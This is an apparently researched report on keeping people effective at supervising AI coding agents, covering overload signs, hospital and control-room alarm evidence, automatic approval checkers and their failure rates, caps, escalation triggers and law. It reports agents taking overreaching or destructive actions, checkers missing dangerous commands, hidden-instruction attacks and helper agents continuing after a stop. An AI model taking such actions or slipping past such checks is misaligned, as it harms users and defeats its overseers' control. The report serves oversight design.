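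Reid and colleagues suggest replaying near misses as well as inventing faults, and comparing what supervisors catch at their normal load with what they catch when they have plenty of time. The difference would show how much the load reduces what they catch. The system must also remove each planted fault as soon as the supervisor answers, or the test could cause the damage it is meant to prevent.

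Planted faults accumulate too slowly to warn a team during a crisis. Ruth answers about 72 requests on an ordinary day. If 3 per cent were planted, as at the airport, she would see about two a day and take roughly ten weeks to see 100. The ten requests that arrived when the database failed would probably have included none. A team can get a useful result sooner by pooling everyone's answers, and can then check whether people miss more planted faults when the other signs look bad.

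### The online shop's afternoon in numbers

The figures below are invented to fit the story of Ruth, Tomasz and their twelve agents. The database fails at two o'clock.

| Sign | 1.30 p.m. | 2.15 p.m. | 2.45 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered in the last 15 minutes | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Utilisation in the last 15 minutes | 33% | 90% | 70% |
| Age of oldest unanswered request | 1 minute | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |
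| Median time per review | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Approved, of the last 20 requests | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| Alerts silenced without a reason | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agents Ruth can describe, of 4 chosen at random | 4 | 3 | 1 |

At 2.45, the oldest request has waited only four minutes, down from twelve, which suggests that the engineers are recovering. Output and utilisation also look better than they did half an hour earlier. But the median review takes ten seconds, down from five minutes, which suggests that the engineers have stopped reading the requests.

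One innocent explanation is that Ruth has found the common cause and needs only a glance at each request. Somebody could check this by carefully reading a few of the approved requests, starting with any that differ from the rest. The refund agent's request lists one test that failed for a different reason, and Ruth approved it anyway. Her answer about the four agents also counts against this explanation, since someone who understood the outage should be able to say what most of the agents were waiting for.

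Utilisation becomes even less helpful after three o'clock. While Tomasz repairs the accounts, ordinary requests take up 60 per cent of Ruth's time and none of his, so the team's average utilisation is 30 per cent, the same as on a quiet day. The team should calculate utilisation for each person and count repairs as work.

The engineers called their senior colleague at four, but they would have called at about 2.13 if they had agreed to do so whenever a request had waited ten minutes.

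### Which signs have evidence behind them

Scores on planted items are the best-supported sign, because they predicted how well baggage screeners found real objects in covert tests. Nobody has repeated that result with faults in agents' work. High utilisation was associated with worse performance in experiments with drones and missiles. Review time was related to detection in the experiment with coding agents, although repairs account for part of the difference.

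The age of the oldest request directly measures delay, but its link to missed faults is a reasonable guess. The links between missed faults and slower responses through a shift, approval rates near 100 per cent, silenced alerts and late calls for help are also reasonable guesses. Supervisors who don't know what an agent is doing should, almost by definition, find its faults harder to catch, but no study seems to have established how many wrong answers about an agent's activity should worry a team. None of the eight signs has a tested threshold for people who supervise AI agents.

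A team could test its signs by planting faults for several months and comparing the readings just before each missed fault with those before each caught one. It would also need to count how often each sign appears when nothing is wrong. Suppose a serious lapse occurs in one ten-minute period out of 200, or about once every four working days. If a sign appeared in 80 per cent of those periods and in 10 per cent of all others, only about one warning in 26 would be real. The team would get about five false warnings a day and could soon learn to ignore them. Requiring two signs at once would reduce the number of false warnings, but by less than if the signs were independent, because a busy hour tends to raise several of them together.

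## Structural remedies and the evidence for them

A warning sign is useful only if the team can act on it. A remedy can reduce the number of requests, spread them out, bring help sooner, make a late answer less harmful, or keep supervisors alert and skilled. The best evidence for a remedy would be a trial in which people missed fewer problems after adopting it. For some popular remedies, researchers have shown only that the number of alarms fell, and others are supported by little more than a sensible argument.

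### Fewer alarms in hospitals

Boston Medical Center ran a widely publicised alarm project on a 24-bed cardiac unit. Linson (2014), in *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue*, reports that the unit had received only warning alarms before life-threatening heart rhythms. The hospital turned warnings into crisis alarms, which require immediate action, and removed many low-level alarms. Nurses adjusted the limits to suit each patient. Fox News' *Boston hospital works to eliminate alarm fatigue* reports that the unit's weekly total fell from 88,000 alarms to 10,000, or from about 520 per bed per day to 60. After the hospital extended the changes to all its medical and surgical units, their weekly total fell from 1 million to 400,000.

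Two research teams studied smaller changes. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues tested a program that prompts nurses to reconsider an alarm's limits, for example when they have silenced it five times in half an hour (*Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, 2018). Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues watched nurses in an Iranian intensive care unit for 100 hours before a series of workshops and 100 hours afterward (*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, 2021).

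| Project | Change in alarms | Effect on response | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston cardiac unit | Down 89% | Staff said it improved | Doctors said care was safer |
| Ruppel and colleagues | Down 2.8% | Fewer nurses reported seeing an important alarm ignored | No alarm-related harm before or after |
| Yousefinya and colleagues | Down 25% (false alarms down 54%) | Effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9% of alarms | Not studied |

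The Boston result is the largest, but its evidence on how staff respond to alarms is one person's impression. PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise* quotes the hospital's head of clinical engineering, who said staff were now "keenly listening for alarms". The software's effect was probably small partly because the unit had already made the easy changes, silencing the alarm for extra heartbeats in 2014 and lengthening the delay on low-oxygen alarms in 2016.

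The Iranian researchers did observe how nurses responded, but the improvement may not mean that nurses behaved differently. True alarms rose from 20 to 51 per cent of the total. If nurses had dealt effectively with 60 per cent of true alarms and 34 per cent of false ones throughout, the larger share of true alarms would explain the whole improvement. None of these projects had a control group, so although together they are good evidence that hospitals can cut alarms, they are weak evidence that patients benefit.

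To adjust limits, people must also be able to work the equipment. Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, gave 30 intensive care nurses 40 routine tasks on the monitor they used at work. Fourteen could not turn off the alarms for an irregular heartbeat. A setting of this kind caused 211 alarms an hour for one patient in San Francisco. Engineers who supervise agents may likewise leave a bad alert rule in place because it is hard to find.

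### Target rates in control rooms

The best-known numerical targets for alarms in the process industries are in EEMUA 191, guidance from a British association of companies that use industrial equipment. Under this guidance, fewer than one alarm every ten minutes per operator is very likely to be acceptable in steady operation, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. In the ten minutes after a major upset, fewer than ten alarms should be manageable, while more than 100 is excessive. Just before the explosion at Milford Haven, each of the two operators was receiving about 125 alarms every ten minutes.

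These targets come mainly from industrial experience, and meeting them does not prove that operators will notice the alarm that matters. They also limit the number of alarms, regardless of how long each takes to handle. At the online shop, two engineers received ten requests within five minutes, or five each, which is manageable under the guidance. But each request needed five minutes of careful work. A useful target for agents would be set in minutes of work, such as no more than ten minutes of unanswered requests per supervisor.

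Control rooms also group alarms that have the same cause. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people supervising agents similarly review a whole unit of related work at once. Grouping would have turned ten requests at the shop into one, and Ruth might have found the broken database sooner. It could also have hidden the refund fault, so the software should show separately any request that differs from the rest, such as one whose test failed when the others timed out.

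### Automatic approval

AI companies have gone further and given most approvals to a second AI model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex can act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. When an action would reach outside the sandbox, a separate agent reviews it, considering what the user asked for and what damage the action could do. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

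If the same ratio held at the online shop, the engineers' 144 requests a day would fall to fewer than one, a larger reduction than any cap or rota could achieve. Whether this is safe depends on what the second model lets through.

Anthropic's automatic check in Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the project without review, since users can undo those edits. Other actions go to a fast filter that errs towards blocking, and a slower model rechecks whatever the filter flags. The check uses the user's messages and the agent's commands but excludes the agent's explanations, so that they cannot influence the decision. The second stage cuts the share of actions wrongly blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

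In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used deliberately ambiguous requests to test Anthropic's check. The results, as reported in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, look much worse.

| Test of an automatic reviewer | Dangerous actions it allowed | Harmless actions it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real overreaching actions and 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
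| Anthropic, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not tested |
| Trębacz and colleagues, artificial overreaching actions | 9.7% | Not tested |
| Ji and colleagues, 253 actions after ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The results differ partly because some actions in the stress test never reached the checker. Among the 160 that did, it still allowed 70 per cent of the dangerous ones. The other main difference is the ambiguity of the instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. That mistake is easy to make when a user says "clean up" without saying what to delete. Anthropic has strengthened the check since this test, but a team that gives vague instructions should still expect a miss rate above 17 per cent.

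Most of the favourable figures come from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm to try 720 attacks that hid instructions in material the agent would read. None succeeded against its newer models with the check switched on. In response, Willison (2026) said he would like more independent confirmation.

An overcautious filter creates extra work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested two models that decide which permissions an agent needs for a task. One withheld a necessary permission in 11 per cent of tasks and the other in 21 per cent, and those tasks would fail or go back to a person. OpenAI lets its automatic code reviewer miss somewhat more faults so that it raises fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a check that is slow or noisy.

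Filters may also do little about bursts of approval requests. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If a broken database led ten agents to attempt the same forbidden shortcut, all ten could reach that limit within minutes and send their requests to the same two people, who would by then be out of practice at answering them.

### When the filter and the agent make the same mistake

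Suppose an agent attempts something harmful once in 1,000 actions and a filter misses one harmful action in ten. If their errors are independent, one action in 10,000 causes harm. But if the agent usually goes wrong because a request is easy to misread, and the filter misreads half of those requests too, about one action in 2,000 causes harm. Reid and colleagues warn that errors may be correlated in this way when one AI model judges another, and that the judge may also tend to agree with the system it evaluates.

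Using a model from a different company may reduce the problem, but it does not help if both models lack the same information. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that had the same user request and the same agent command. In one task of each pair, the command ran a harmless tool. In the other, the tool also deleted or overwrote a protected file. A checker that reads only the request and the command cannot tell the two tasks apart.

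Without any approval, 72 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With Anthropic's automatic check, 63 per cent did, although the check ran on an OpenAI model and the agent on a Chinese one. A stricter checker that read the whole conversation reduced harm to 18 per cent but blocked 62 per cent of the harmless versions of the tasks. Wu and colleagues then ran each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and showed the checker what had changed. Harm fell to 8 per cent, and the checker blocked only 1 per cent of the harmless versions. Approval took about three seconds either way.

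People may also miss the dangerous commands that the filter misses. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers, the automatic filter allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of these (5 per cent), compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. The commands that the filter missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to recognise too. If these testers had reviewed the commands that the filter allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

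Those testers were answering a long run of routine prompts, and a person who sees three requests a day may read them far more carefully. A good filter also makes bad requests a larger share of what remains, which should reduce the tendency to miss rare faults. Neither benefit extends to actions the filter has already approved. A team could have a person read a random sample of those actions each week, along with their observed effects.

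Summaries by a second model carry a similar risk, since they can repeat the agent's mistakes, as the green ticks did in the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking summaries against the raw log of actions. This would reveal an action the summary left out, but not that a harmless-looking command had harmful effects.

### Limits on span

Capping the number of agents per person is the most direct way to prevent overload, but no published trial appears to have tested a cap. The case for one rests on the queueing models, the 70 per cent utilisation threshold from drone and missile experiments, and the higher rate of complications when anaesthetists covered more rooms. These are reasons to expect a cap to help, but they do not establish the right number for coding agents.

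The earlier factory queue example, in which agents work for 20 minutes and then need two minutes of attention, at least provides a way to estimate how much a cap would reduce output.

| Agents per supervisor | Supervisor busy | Mean wait before service | Agents working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Over 99% | 18 minutes | 10.0 |
| 11 | 84% | 4.3 minutes | 8.4 |
| 8 | 66% | 2.2 minutes | 6.6 |

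Going from twenty agents to eleven removes 45 per cent of the agents but reduces output by only 16 per cent. Going from eleven to eight reduces output by another 21 per cent. A company might accept this second, larger loss for work on customers' payments but not for drafts of internal documents.

A fixed number of agents is also a crude measure, since one agent may send a request every five minutes and another once a day. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting review load separately for each level of risk, which avoids this problem. In a simple version, no new task would start while any request has been waiting for more than five minutes.

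Even a sensible cap on average workload doesn't prevent a burst of problems when something the agents share breaks. Staggered starts and a spare supervisor can help, as they do in operating rooms. A company can also reduce what its agents share. If the shop had split its twelve agents between two test databases, one database failing would have stopped about half as many agents at once. Failures would be more frequent with two databases, but two small bursts on different days are much easier to handle than one large one.

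### Fixed triggers for calling help

Hospitals have tried to get staff to call for help sooner by writing down when they must. A rapid response team, or medical emergency team, is a group of intensive care staff who come to an ordinary ward when a patient meets a criterion, such as a pulse above 140 or a systolic blood pressure below 90. Ward staff may also call the team simply because they are worried.

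The MERIT trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2005, randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce emergency teams. Staff at those hospitals called an emergency team 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 times at the other hospitals. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.9 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

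One likely reason is that staff often did not call the team. They called it for only 30 per cent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care unexpectedly. The trial also had limited power to detect a modest benefit, and emergency teams in the other hospitals sometimes treated patients whose hearts had not stopped. *Rapid response systems* (Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon, 2015) pooled later studies and found about a third fewer cardiac arrests among adults in hospitals with such teams. Most of those studies compared a hospital before and after it introduced a team, so other improvements may explain part of the fall.

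MERIT is therefore fairly weak evidence about whether early help works, but good evidence that a written rule does not ensure an early call. Somebody still had to notice that the patient met the criteria and make the call. Ruth and Tomasz might have broken such a rule too, since the queue always seemed about to clear. Software can remove the decision to call by contacting the senior colleague automatically when a request has waited ten minutes.

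The trigger has to suit the normal load. In the queueing model, a supervisor with eleven agents gets about 200 requests a day, and one in eight waits more than ten minutes. The software would therefore call a colleague about 24 times a day, and the colleague would soon mute it. The shop's engineers each have six agents, which make requests less often, and the same model predicts about one unnecessary call every two working days. That seems acceptable if help comes at 2.13 instead of four o'clock. If every useful threshold would produce constant calls, the team probably has too many agents per person.

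The colleague also needs to be free to help. If they are supervising eight other agents, each call for help moves the overload to them.

### Making delay less costly

A late answer matters less if the agent can wait without harm. Coding agents can often save their work and stop, but they have to be designed to stop safely. Anthropic ends the run if an agent reaches the limit on blocked actions and nobody is present to ask, which prevents an indefinite wait but may leave a job half finished. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a request from a scheduled cloud run instead stays in the run's own session until somebody opens it and answers. This preserves the work, but people may not notice that the run is waiting.

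When an agent that has delegated work stops, its helpers may carry on. Reid and colleagues recommend that a stop signal pass down to every agent the first one started, and that each agent have a time limit in case the signal fails.

The other half of the remedy is making agents' actions reversible. Wu and colleagues compared their checker with YoloFS, which shows the agent what its command changed and lets it undo the changes. Their checker is independent of the agent and judges changes before they become permanent. With YoloFS, the agent undid nothing in 36 of 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm. The overall harm rate was 35 per cent with YoloFS and 8 per cent with the checker. Undoing changes therefore works better when the agent that made them does not decide whether to undo them.

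A sealed copy of a workspace can restore a deleted file, but it cannot recall an email, payment or password that has already been sent out. Wu and colleagues blocked network access during their tests for this reason. They also did not test attackers who knew how the checker worked. An approval gate is best kept for irreversible actions, where a delay does less harm than a mistake.

Stopping many agents at once also loses a lot of working time. If the shop pauses all twelve agents for an hour, it loses twelve agent-hours, and somebody must then check and restart each one. At five minutes per agent, that is another hour of work for one person, or half an hour for two, while the team is trying to recover. Restarting a few at a time would spread the work. A stopped agent can also be a hazard, as Waymo's cars were. A coding agent that stops while it has a shared database locked would hold up all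 the others.

A good record makes the restart quicker. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching a short, readable note to each piece of delegated work, giving its objective, who assigned it, who received it and the relevant background. They also propose a test in which reviewers try to reconstruct what happened in a finished job, and the team measures how long they take and what they miss. The test would be worth running before an outage, since a record that takes twenty minutes to understand is of little use to someone who has twelve to read.

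### Breaks, handovers and practice

Fewer requests and earlier help do not keep a supervisor alert or skilled. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts for long-running work and regular practice doing the underlying job without AI. They would also remove volume targets and assign reviews to someone who does not benefit from the approval. Missing a planted error could trigger a break or retraining. These proposals draw on research in other fields, and nobody seems to have tested them together on people who supervise agents.

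Breaks are the best-supported remedy, because they restored detection in Mackworth's laboratory vigilance experiments. They could help less when someone is approving agents' requests, since that work is less monotonous than watching a clock hand. A team could test this easily by planting faults shortly before and after breaks and comparing how many are caught.

Unlike breaks alone, rotation risks losing information each time the supervisor changes. Structured handovers can reduce that loss. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied nine children's hospital training programmes that taught doctors a standard order for handing over patients. The doctor going off duty says how ill the patient is, what has happened, what remains to be done and what might go wrong, and the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.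 Medical errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent. The study only compared each hospital before and after the change, but it measured harm, which few studies of these remedies do.

For agents, the same order would cover which agent is in trouble, what it has done, what it is waiting for and what to do if it fails. If supervisors change every two hours and overlap for 15 minutes, the overlap takes an eighth of an extra person's time. A team of two may do better with more breaks and less rotation.

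Evidence on practice without automation comes largely from aviation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' manual control of the aircraft was still fairly good, but they had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising an instrument failure. Similarly, a supervisor of coding agents might still remember how to write code long after losing the habit of working out why it fails.

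Reid and colleagues suggest keeping some decisions for people so they stay in practice. At the shop, Ruth could write one of the twelve pieces herself each week, preferably a difficult one. This would take longer than giving the piece to an agent, and the benefit would appear only months later, so a manager under pressure is likely to drop it first.

### What caps and stops give up

The main objection to these remedies is that they take away much of what makes agents useful, which is that work gets done while people do something else. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* argues that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, and reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with automatic approval. Anthropic also found that business users who adopted it completed about 25 per cent more sets of code changes.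 Those users chose the setting and may have been more productive already, but few people would deny that constant interruptions slow agents down.

A cap reduces output less than it seems to, since agents beyond the supervisor's capacity mostly wait. This becomes less true as agents become more independent. If each agent needs a person only once a week, then under the queueing model one supervisor could handle hundreds of agents, and a cap of eight would leave nearly all of that capacity unused.

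The 25 per cent figure is also only a count of changes, and doesn't measure how many were correct or how much repair they needed. The remedies don't have to apply to everything, either. A team can let agents edit files freely where it can undo the edits, and keep caps and gates for payments, customer data and working systems. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to such systems themselves.

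A more radical objection is that human reviewers should be removed altogether, because tired ones add very little. In Anthropic's test, people stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the automatic check did. This is a strong argument against asking people to approve hundreds of routine commands, but a much weaker one against having a rested person review a handful of consequential decisions, which the test did not examine. In response to the view that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary, Mitchell and colleagues doubt that agents can be free of failure when users want conflicting things.

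Companies have the most to gain from filtering routine work automatically and making agents' steps reversible, which reduce supervisors' load without restricting the agents. Caps and forced stops do restrict agents, but they are worth using where mistakes are hard to undo and people still have to make the decision.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, which includes interpreting their output, staying aware of automation bias and stopping them. Organisations that use such systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no maximum number of systems per person and no general response time. For some uses of remote biometric identification, it requires two people to confirm a match but does not limit how many matches they may check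 in an hour. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

Two widely used voluntary standards, the AI Risk Management Framework from the American standards agency NIST and the international ISO/IEC 42001, also leave staffing to each organisation. Mitchell and colleagues observe that rules of this kind describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can.

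Some other kinds of supervision have legal limits on span. California allows at most two intensive care patients per nurse, and Medicare pays for an anaesthetist's medical direction of at most four cases at once. The closest example for AI is a December 2023 guideline from China's transport ministry, which calls for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. Waymo's ratio of roughly 43 cars per person is about 14 times as high, although its staff respond to requests for help from the cars and do not watch each one continuously.

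A legal maximum can also be higher than the safest level. In the study of 23 American hospitals, complications rose as anaesthetists supervised more operations at once, even within the Medicare limit. A fixed ratio of agents to supervisors would soon be out of date, because the attention agents need changes with every new model. A rule could instead require a company to show, in an unannounced drill where many agents fail for the same reason, that its supervisors answer urgent requests while the damage is still easy to undo.
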